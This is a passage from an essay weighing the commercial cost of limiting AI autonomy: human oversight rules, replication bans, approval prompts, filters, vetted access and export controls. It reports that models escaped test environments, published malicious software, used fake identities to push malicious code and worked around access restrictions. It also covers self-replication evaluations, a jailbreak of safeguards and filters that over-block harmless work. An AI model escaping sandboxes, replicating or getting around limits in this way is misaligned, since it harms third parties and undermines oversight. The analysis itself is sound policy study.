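Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) is at the other extreme. In GATE, more computing power automates a growing share of tasks, and companies reinvest the proceeds in more computing power. Once AI can do nearly all tasks, a company can expand its workforce by building data centres, so a shortage of people no longer holds back growth. Most of the labour AI would replace is ordinary work, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect automating it to be worth more than automating research.

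GATE's fast growth depends on the human share of work falling towards zero, so the rule could reduce growth most in that model. Even there, a light rule might still allow a great deal of growth. If people had to do 1% of the work, Amdahl's law would cap the increase in output per person at a hundredfold, which an economy growing at 30% a year would take nearly 18 years to reach. If they had to do 20%, the cap would be fivefold, and the economy would reach it in about six years. In practice the rule would slow growth well before either date, but whether people must do 1% or 20% of the work matters much more than whether the law uses the word "autonomous".

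Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model in which users choose how capable AI becomes and how widely companies adopt it, covers cases between these extremes. It divides work into tasks that AI leaves unchanged, augments, automates or creates. Even in scenarios where AI roughly doubles economic growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages stay flat or rise. Pay and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse only when growth is faster than anything in economic history. This suggests AI could add a lot of growth before it has to replace people on a large scale, although the result depends on the user's assumptions.

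### What customers hand over now

The best public record of how people delegate work to AI is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on anonymised use of Claude. An automated classifier sorts conversations by how the user and Claude work together. The Index counts a conversation as automation if, for instance, the user gives Claude a task and gets the result with little back-and-forth. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, revises the work with it or asks it for feedback.

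The split between augmentation and automation in ordinary chat is close to even. Anthropic (2026) classed 56% of conversations as augmentation and 41% as automation in January 2025. Automation was slightly ahead by August, but augmentation led again in November, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report.

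Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its API (the interface that programs use) delegate much more than chat users do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses through the API involved automation, compared with about 50% in chat. In February 2026, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply, possibly in part because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to supply a large share of that traffic. Claude Code splits each job into many small requests, which the Index labels as distinct tasks, so the automated share can change a lot even if customers delegate as much as before.

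Users delegate most to coding agents. An early study of 500,000 coding interactions, the *Anthropic Economic Index* on software development, classed 79% of Claude Code conversations as automation. Of the organisations in Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% use coding agents for production code. But people stay involved when they delegate. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

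In June 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of how much autonomy people give Claude in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest came from differences in the kinds of output they produced. The difference in autonomy is clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Evidently people can produce a blog post either way. A rule requiring the 13-round version would take them longer, but nobody has compared the quality of the posts.

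The June report also found that people tend to delegate more on the kinds of output that use more computing. Across output types in chat and Cowork, average autonomy and median computing use had a correlation of 0.68. API customers pay for the amount of text the model processes and produces, so the kinds of work that people delegate more probably bring in more revenue too. But the correlation is across types of output, not customers or dollars, and it doesn't show whether either factor causes the other.

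However, the same report found that work-related conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computing as those from the worst-paid third. Claude produced 34% more per turn and users took 53% more turns, so the most valuable work involved more from both. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months delegated less, revised more and succeeded more often, even on the same kinds of task. This does not prove that staying involved causes success, because people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. But it makes it unlikely that having to take part is the main thing holding experienced users back.

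All these figures are a limited guide to the AI industry. They cover one company's products, and coding makes up about a third of Claude use, although computing and mathematical jobs are only 4% of American employment. The API data leave out customers who reach Claude through cloud providers. The classifications are also based only on the conversation, so if someone asks for a translation and gets it in one reply, the Index counts it as automation even if that person then checks every line. Use that the Index counts as automation may therefore comply with a rule that a person must be in charge.

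### When people become the bottleneck

Anthropic's staff are probably closer than most customers to the point where human involvement becomes expensive. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), adds that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research division and that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) each as in December 2025. Commits measure volume better than value, but the increase is still impressive given that employees were starting and steering the sessions.

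The same study shows how much that steering slows agents down. According to the Korean summary, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, while *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the 80% as a share of delays. If it is a share of total time, an agent that never had to wait could finish up to five times sooner. The company would gain less than that, because employees work on other things while an agent waits. Managing agents has also grown from 10% to 22% of their work. At Anthropic, then, requiring people to answer every question an agent asks would already be costly, although requiring them to set its goals and approve the result might not be.

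Other companies seem to be at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described reduced hiring but few layoffs. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. That fits the theory of chains, since a company that only adds AI to an old process keeps all the old handovers. It also means the cost of a rule will depend on whether companies can design their work around the rule from the start.

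Human involvement in difficult work may still be worth the time it takes. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), McCrory says that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable there. Models have improved a great deal since his data from November 2025, so people are presumably no longer useful for some tasks where they helped then. But as long as errors build up over long tasks, many customers will keep someone in charge whether or not the law requires it.

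### Present and projected value

For present use, the 45% automation rate in chat is a reasonable low estimate of how much customers delegate, and the 77% to 79% in business API traffic and early Claude Code is a reasonable high one. Roughly half to four fifths of the value therefore probably comes from handing over whole tasks. The share of revenue is likely in the upper part of that range, because delegated work uses more computing and coding agents seem to have driven much of the growth in 2026. This is only a rough guess, because no published figure isolates revenue from coding agents across the industry.

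Much less of the value depends on AI working without human oversight. If a rule required a person to approve the plan and the finished work, and this reduced the value of what customers delegate by a tenth, the loss would be 5% to 8% of the total value. If the rule instead required approval at every step and halved the value of delegated work, the loss would be 25% to 40%. Such rules would most affect uses that run unattended, such as customer support and sales outreach. The share of API traffic devoted to automating sales and outreach at least doubled in the three months to February 2026, so the affected part of the market may be growing quickly.

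The range is much wider for projected value. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, people could keep a small share of tasks until about 2100 with no visible effect on income. In GATE or the fast case, output could grow to some multiple of today's level with people still involved, but almost all growth beyond that depends on removing them from the work. The multiple depends on how much human work the rule requires. Investors who expect AI companies to capture a large part of the world's wages are betting on something like GATE or the fast case.

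Present and projected value differ mainly because customers now use AI for parts of jobs and still need people to do the rest and catch mistakes. A rule that keeps those people in place would therefore remove little of AI's present value. Projections assume that AI will become fast and reliable enough for the person to be the main cost, and each hour of required review would then mean far more lost output. There is plenty of room for AI use to grow. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory perform 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% of those in office administration, well above the share people use Claude for in its own data. In Anthropic's June survey, more than a third of respondents, most of them frequent users, expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year.

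## Limiting what AI agents may do on their own

Requiring people to stay involved in routine work could become expensive, but customers would hardly notice a ban on autonomous replication. A company pays for an agent to finish a job, and has no use for one that copies itself to computers nobody assigned to it and keeps running after the job is over. Banning this should cost almost nothing, as long as the rule can prohibit the act without restricting the underlying skills.

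### Autonomous replication

Evaluators usually break replication into component skills. The system has to obtain computing power, install and run a model on it, earn or hold enough money to pay for it, and keep running when something fails or somebody tries to shut it down. Most of this is ordinary cloud administration. Launching a large website, for example, involves renting servers, installing programs on them and setting them to restart after a crash, and an agent that can do all this is worth paying for.

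*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test that shows how close dangerous behavior is to useful work. The test looks for self-replication by giving agents a standard administrative job called load balancing, which means keeping a model available to users as demand rises and falls. Human administrators often do this by starting more copies of the model. A newer version of the test adds an automated process that keeps scaling the service down to reclaim resources. The copying becomes more dangerous if the agent ignores a resource quota or an instruction not to spread.

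In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of these component skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks varied more. Both models are now several generations old. AISI's measure of replication skill rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although none of the models it tested tried to replicate spontaneously.

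Those AISI figures appear in a newer evaluation, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), whose title is its main result. It considers both people who deliberately release a self-replicating agent and agents that replicate on their own initiative. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release one, and that containment will become much harder once such agents can run on cheap hardware. The evidence that agents will replicate on their own initiative is weaker. Some have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but typically only when something specific in the situation triggered the attempt.

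*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, is more cautious and calls the evidence on replication speculative. Of the two 2025 studies it weighs, one weakly supports the idea that models can replicate, while the other, RepliBench, suggests that they fell short. Neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period while overcoming realistic obstacles, such as acquiring resources and avoiding detection. Both studies predate the May result, so the review is a better guide to what a full demonstration would require than to what current models can do.

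A law can forbid AI agents from replicating without permission even if no developer can remove the skills that replication requires. Replication differs from cloud administration mostly in whether someone has permitted it. A workable rule would require that a person or company has authorised every running copy and can shut it down. Permission from the computer's owner would not be enough, because an agent with money could rent a server. Companies that use agents for load balancing could comply by setting a maximum number of copies.

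An AI system that has already escaped will not obey the law, so the rule would have to apply to developers and cloud companies. Developers would have to protect their models' parameters, since a model cannot run anywhere else without them, and cloud companies would have to check who is renting their computers. Neither duty would take much away from paying customers. Developers cannot protect the parameters of open-weight models, however, because anyone can already copy them. The rule would still sacrifice little commercial value, but it would protect people less as those models improved.

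### A ban on full autonomy

Open-ended agency is harder to restrict because customers want a good deal of it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up, and would prohibit only the highest. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer has written. At the third, it chooses a tool and how to use it, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, so the developer no longer decides what the system can do.

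The paper then examines how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and finds that most of the risks grow. An agent connected to a bank account could empty it, and steps that seem safe individually could be harmful in combination. At the first four levels of autonomy, a developer can limit the damage by controlling which code the agent can reach. But an agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that the developer did not foresee. To show why people should keep the ability to say no, the paper describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

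Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, though their own analysis partly supports the objection that it is useful. They accept that agents can become more helpful, more efficient and more relevant to each user as autonomy increases. They also mention the hope that fully autonomous AGI could help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains, but argue that people should keep some control even over AGI.

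The reply is much stronger if writing and running new code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, as the paper's table of levels suggests. Coding agents do this routinely, and they seem to have driven much of the industry's recent growth. But the paper's introduction gives a narrower definition, under which the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that can work on only one project and cannot override its limits would then be acceptable. A restriction based on the narrower definition is easier to defend, and it would preserve most of the commercial value if developers could find constraints that are reliable and don't hinder the agents' useful work.

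### Asking for approval

The most familiar constraint is to make the agent ask before it acts. This prevents irreversible mistakes if the person reads the request, but it slows any job with many steps. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were safe. To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

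An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Human testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both checks would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product decision, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Developers may well be more careful with code they care about, but their settings suggest otherwise. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different people may choose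 each mode.

People seem to pay more attention to approval requests that matter more. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that users read the plans. Requiring approval only for plans and a few consequential actions could therefore be safer and take less of users' time than requiring it at every step.

Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If approval requests caused the whole difference, requiring them would cut output by a fifth. The effect may be smaller because productive teams may have adopted auto mode sooner. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. The mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row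 or 20 in a session.

Auto mode still missed about one in nine of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once without approving their steps, but manually reviews any work that affects another team.

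### Agents on real systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the AI platform where Mitchell and colleagues worked when they wrote their paper. Fortune (2026) reported that this led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, and later found a fourth.

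All four incidents happened during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software despite considerable evidence that the systems involved were real, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

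AISI had a similar incident, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. This human check worked, perhaps because the maintainer was judging a single contribution from a stranger, whereas Anthropic's testers were clicking through a long series of routine requests.

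Anthropic and AISI both ran their tests without the usual safeguards against hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do such things. Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers conditions closer to ordinary use. It disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. The tasks included web searches, form-filling and data collection, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

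### Limits on access, money and time

A restricted account gives an agent only the permissions that its job requires. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Claude Code's auto mode caught the mistake, but Claude could not have made it from an account that lacked the power to grant that role. The main drawback is the work of setting up the limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from other systems, as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. A company might configure a payroll agent once and use it for years. A general assistant that does something different every day would keep running into its limits, so this restriction reduces the value of generality more than the value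 of autonomy.

A spending cap limits how much money an agent can lose, and makes replication harder because computing power costs money. It would slow purchasing and large computing jobs, but a cap slightly above the normal cost of a job should rarely interrupt legitimate work. A cap protects less well against other harms. For example, during its worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to find money for a service it needed, failed, and found a free alternative.

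Time limits prevent an agent from pursuing a bad approach indefinitely. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an eight-hour limit would have ended all of them early, possibly before they did any damage. But customers value long runs. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, has agents do research overnight and return finished work for review in the morning. Such a company would lose little if a person could review the agent's progress for a few minutes and then allow several more hours of work. A time limit would still not stop an agent from doing serious damage in its first hour.

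These are judgements about how the limits work, because there seems to be no public data on spending caps or time limits comparable to Anthropic's approval study. The evidence for cutting off internet access is better. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation would also have kept AISI's agents away from the people they targeted.

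A complete ban on internet access would be expensive for a commercial product, though. An isolated agent can still rewrite software or analyse a company's files, but it cannot check today's prices, book a flight or use a supplier's website. Access to a list of permitted sites would let it do some of these tasks. AISI is building finer network controls for its hacking tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in those tests.

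Anthropic's October suspension is a much narrower restriction. It covers internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, so it does not directly take anything away from customers. According to the Korean summary, it will last until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. The suspension mainly limits what the company can learn, because a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because its agents needed to download tools.

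A model's behavior in a test without internet access may also poorly predict its behavior with access. In simulated versions of the incidents, two newer Claude models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic therefore cannot be sure whether they would have stopped on the real internet.

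The wider response to the incidents also took time away from other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous roles. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped developing models, and neither seems to have published an estimate of the cost. Anthropic also built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a system might eventually let the company restore access without relying on the model to stay within its limits.

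Less than two weeks after disclosing that it had suspended its test agents' internet access, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which asks customers to approve fewer of their agents' actions, would become the default in most Claude apps. The difference in treatment has some justification, because the test models in the July incidents lacked the safeguards that customers' agents have. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that auto mode would have blocked two.

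## Withholding hacking and weapons-relevant skills from the public version of a model

Fable 5 has those hacking filters because Anthropic wanted to sell a model it had considered too dangerous for general release. In April, Anthropic had given a preview of Mythos only to organisations that defend important software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the successor as two products: Fable 5 for anyone, and Mythos 5, with some filters removed, for the security teams and infrastructure providers in Glasswing.

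Both products cost $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the customer sends and $50 per million that the model produces. This was double the price of Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, so Anthropic still sold Fable as its premium product despite withholding the dangerous skills. But because the two products cost the same, their prices can't be used to estimate how much the withheld skills are worth.

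### How the filters work

Fable's safety classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier detects any of these, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the customer is notified. The hacking classifier covers every stage of a break-in, including scouting the target and moving from one computer to the next. The Hacker News (2026) described a test in which Anthropic set the classifiers to block requests outright. Fable made no progress on any offensive task, though nobody in that test was trying to get around the classifiers. In separate tests, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way to defeat them and found none, although AISI made some progress towards one.

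The filters also block a lot of harmless work, partly on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they block clearly dangerous requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find security flaws, which both defenders and attackers make. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

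A hypothetical example shows why a company might do this. Suppose 1,000 of every million security requests come from attackers. A lenient classifier might catch 900 of those attacks and block 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A strict one might catch 990 attacks and block 10% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000. The strict classifier blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each extra attack it stops. That is worthwhile if the attacks could shut down hospitals, but not if the attackers could get the same help from another model.

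The margin also makes small filter failures less dangerous. Someone who gets slightly past the filters will usually get help only with requests that are probably harmless, not with the skills that Anthropic most wants to withhold.

### From launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5, but fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise classifier. It also announced, on August 7, that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmless content, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on them.

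After the update, Fable could interpret lab results, explain symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this meant people could not yet use it for professional biology or drug development. Legitimate and dangerous work can be very hard to tell apart in these fields. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. To make a live vaccine, they have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

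Fable 5.1, released on September 1, did something similar for security work. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reported a 60% reduction in false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) made a narrower claim, that some users saw roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, the new filters blocked fewer harmless requests than those at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than the filters on Opus 5, a cheaper model.

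If both reductions applied to every customer and started from the launch figure of 5%, between 0.75% and 2% of sessions would still involve a fallback, depending on how the 5% was divided between biology and security.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, restricted security requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic lowered the price of both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to $8 and $40 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic lists a separate Mythos score only where the filters make a difference, and it lists none for coding or office work, so the two products are still practically the same for most customers.

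### Sessions and revenue

The 5% figure counts every fallback, including those that correctly stopped something dangerous, so it is not a false positive rate. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK treated it as one and said legitimate security prompts had triggered the filters far more often in their own tests. The triggers included "CVEs", the catalogue entries for publicly known flaws, which security staff often discuss at work. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics to Opus 4.8.

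These are early impressions, not measurements, but they are compatible with Anthropic's average. If security analysts account for 2% of sessions and half of their sessions fall back, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate, so the average could stay below 5% even if Fable were nearly useless to them. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* (2026) pointed out the day after the launch that the affected minority might include some of the most important customers.

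The later improvements may have done little for that minority. Unblocking questions about lab results prevents many fallbacks, but it barely helps a virologist whose work is still on the restricted list.

The length of a session matters too. If each request has a small, independent chance p of triggering a filter by mistake, then

chance of at least one false positive in a session of n requests = 1 − (1 − p)^n

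If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, a chat of ten requests has a 1% chance of at least one, while an agent's job of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance. Long jobs bring in more revenue, so they could account for a larger share of affected revenue than of affected sessions. But diverting one request out of 1,000 may barely affect the result.

The loss in revenue could therefore be well below 5% or well above it. If the filters affected 5% of revenue and the weaker model kept 60% of that, the loss would be 2%. If the affected customers accounted for 10% of revenue and took all their business elsewhere, the loss would be 10%. Some evidence suggests that customers cared about the filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His business benefits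 when customers use several models, but in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Anthropic also listed safeguards among the complaints it was addressing. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly despite the filters, but nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without them.

Customers also lose less from a fallback as the weaker model improves. Opus 5 is cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a biologist whose request goes to Opus 5 may still get a very good answer. Security customers have not benefited in the same way, because their restricted requests still go to the same model as in June. The gap between what they get and what Mythos can do has probably widened with each release.

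The safeguards also affected customers who never asked about hacking or biology. Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on these models for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, but many companies had insisted that it keep none of their data. In September it announced a system that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), the company developed this system with more than 100 customers, including banks and healthcare companies. Companies also need to know whether a bad answer came from the model or from a filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable had quietly weakened its answers about cutting-edge AI development, which made the two harder to tell apart.

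### The case for a cautious release

The best defence of the filters is that customers would not have had Fable without them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that people were wrong to compare Fable with Mythos, because Anthropic was never going to sell Mythos to everyone. Without the filters, Opus would have handled all of customers' requests instead of about 5%. Customers who disliked the new terms could also keep using Opus 4.8 on the old ones.

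This is a good argument against delaying the release. Most customers got a much better model sooner, and a security analyst whose every request fell back to Opus was hardly worse off than the day before. But it barely addresses what customers lose because of the filters, which is the difference between Fable and the same model without them. That loss becomes a commercial problem once a rival sells similar skills with fewer limits, because customers will then compare Fable with the rival's product instead of with Opus.

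### Vetted customers

Developers can reduce the loss through trusted access, which lets vetted users with a legitimate purpose use the restricted skills. If those users are few and easy to identify, vetting them could preserve most of the revenue that a filter puts at risk.

Anthropic started with very few vetted users. Around the time of the launch, it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic also planned to remove the biology filters for a small number of life scientists. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos to more vetted users.

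In August, Anthropic found a way to offer customers some of the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes most of the risk to letting people instruct the model directly. In Anthropic's Claude Security product, a company chooses some of its own code, and Mythos scans it and lists flaws with suggested fixes. A person must approve each fix. The product gives customers no way to ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build Mythos into their tools on the same principle.

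This is more precise than a topic filter, which infers intent from the wording of a request. It preserves much of the value of finding flaws while withholding most of the skill of exploiting them. However, it works only for jobs that somebody has turned into a product. An analyst investigating an unusual break-in needs to ask questions that no product designer anticipated.

By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 itself, at the same price as Fable 5.2. A customer who passes the vetting loses little except some privacy and the time spent on it.

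Those who fail the vetting, or can't apply, lose much more than those who pass. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, which suggests that independent researchers and students can't use it. Glasswing favours defenders of critical infrastructure that meet strict security requirements, but a small hospital or water company may need help because it can't meet them. Claude Security is open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans. Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software, which should help some volunteers indirectly.

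Constellation Research expects trusted access to create a market hierarchy, in which access to the less restricted model matters as much as the model itself. An approved company would have an advantage over a start-up that Anthropic has not approved. Total revenue might hardly change, since the approved company would buy more, but competition would weaken. Anthropic also decides privately whom to approve, though publishing detailed criteria would presumably help dishonest applicants.

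### The June export controls

Researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable's safeguards that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on June 12, three days after the launch, with export controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

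The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, and computing power for testing.

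Weaker models than Fable apparently also have the skill that caused the alarm. Anthropic found that several of them, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reported that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If its account is right, the government shut down the whole product because the safeguards had a gap in their safety margin, which covers requests that are unlikely to be dangerous.

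Nineteen days is 5.2% of a year, and losing that share of Fable's annual sales would cost about as much as losing 5% of its sessions all year with no substitute. Anthropic lost less overall because customers could use its other models in the meantime. The uncertainty may have been more expensive. A company that builds its business on a model now has to plan for losing access overnight, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

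Anthropic also made the filters stricter to get Fable back. A new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The dispute about hacking therefore made Anthropic's coding product worse, though the September update reversed at least some of the damage.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for judging how serious such failures are. The scale would be based on how much a failure adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still need to do, and how easily others could discover it. The June case would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale could save a great deal of money, because no filter is perfect, and selective restriction is expensive if any minor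 failure might take the whole product off the market.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI restricts hacking skills in much the same way. By June, only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners had unrestricted access to its most capable security models. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit the strongest hacking skills to trusted testers at first.

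Fewer customers have a reason to leave Anthropic because its closest rival has similar limits. A security team that tires of Fable's filters cannot get everything it wants by switching to Astra. Both companies also chose to sell the rest of the model widely, which suggests that they expect to keep most of the revenue despite the restriction. These limits cannot stop customers from moving to a capable model whose developer imposes none, and Kimi's performance in Anthropic's June tests suggests that customers can already do so for simpler security work.

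### New attacks on cryptography

In December 2026 the two companies extended their restrictions to knowledge that neither had offered for sale. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said they had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

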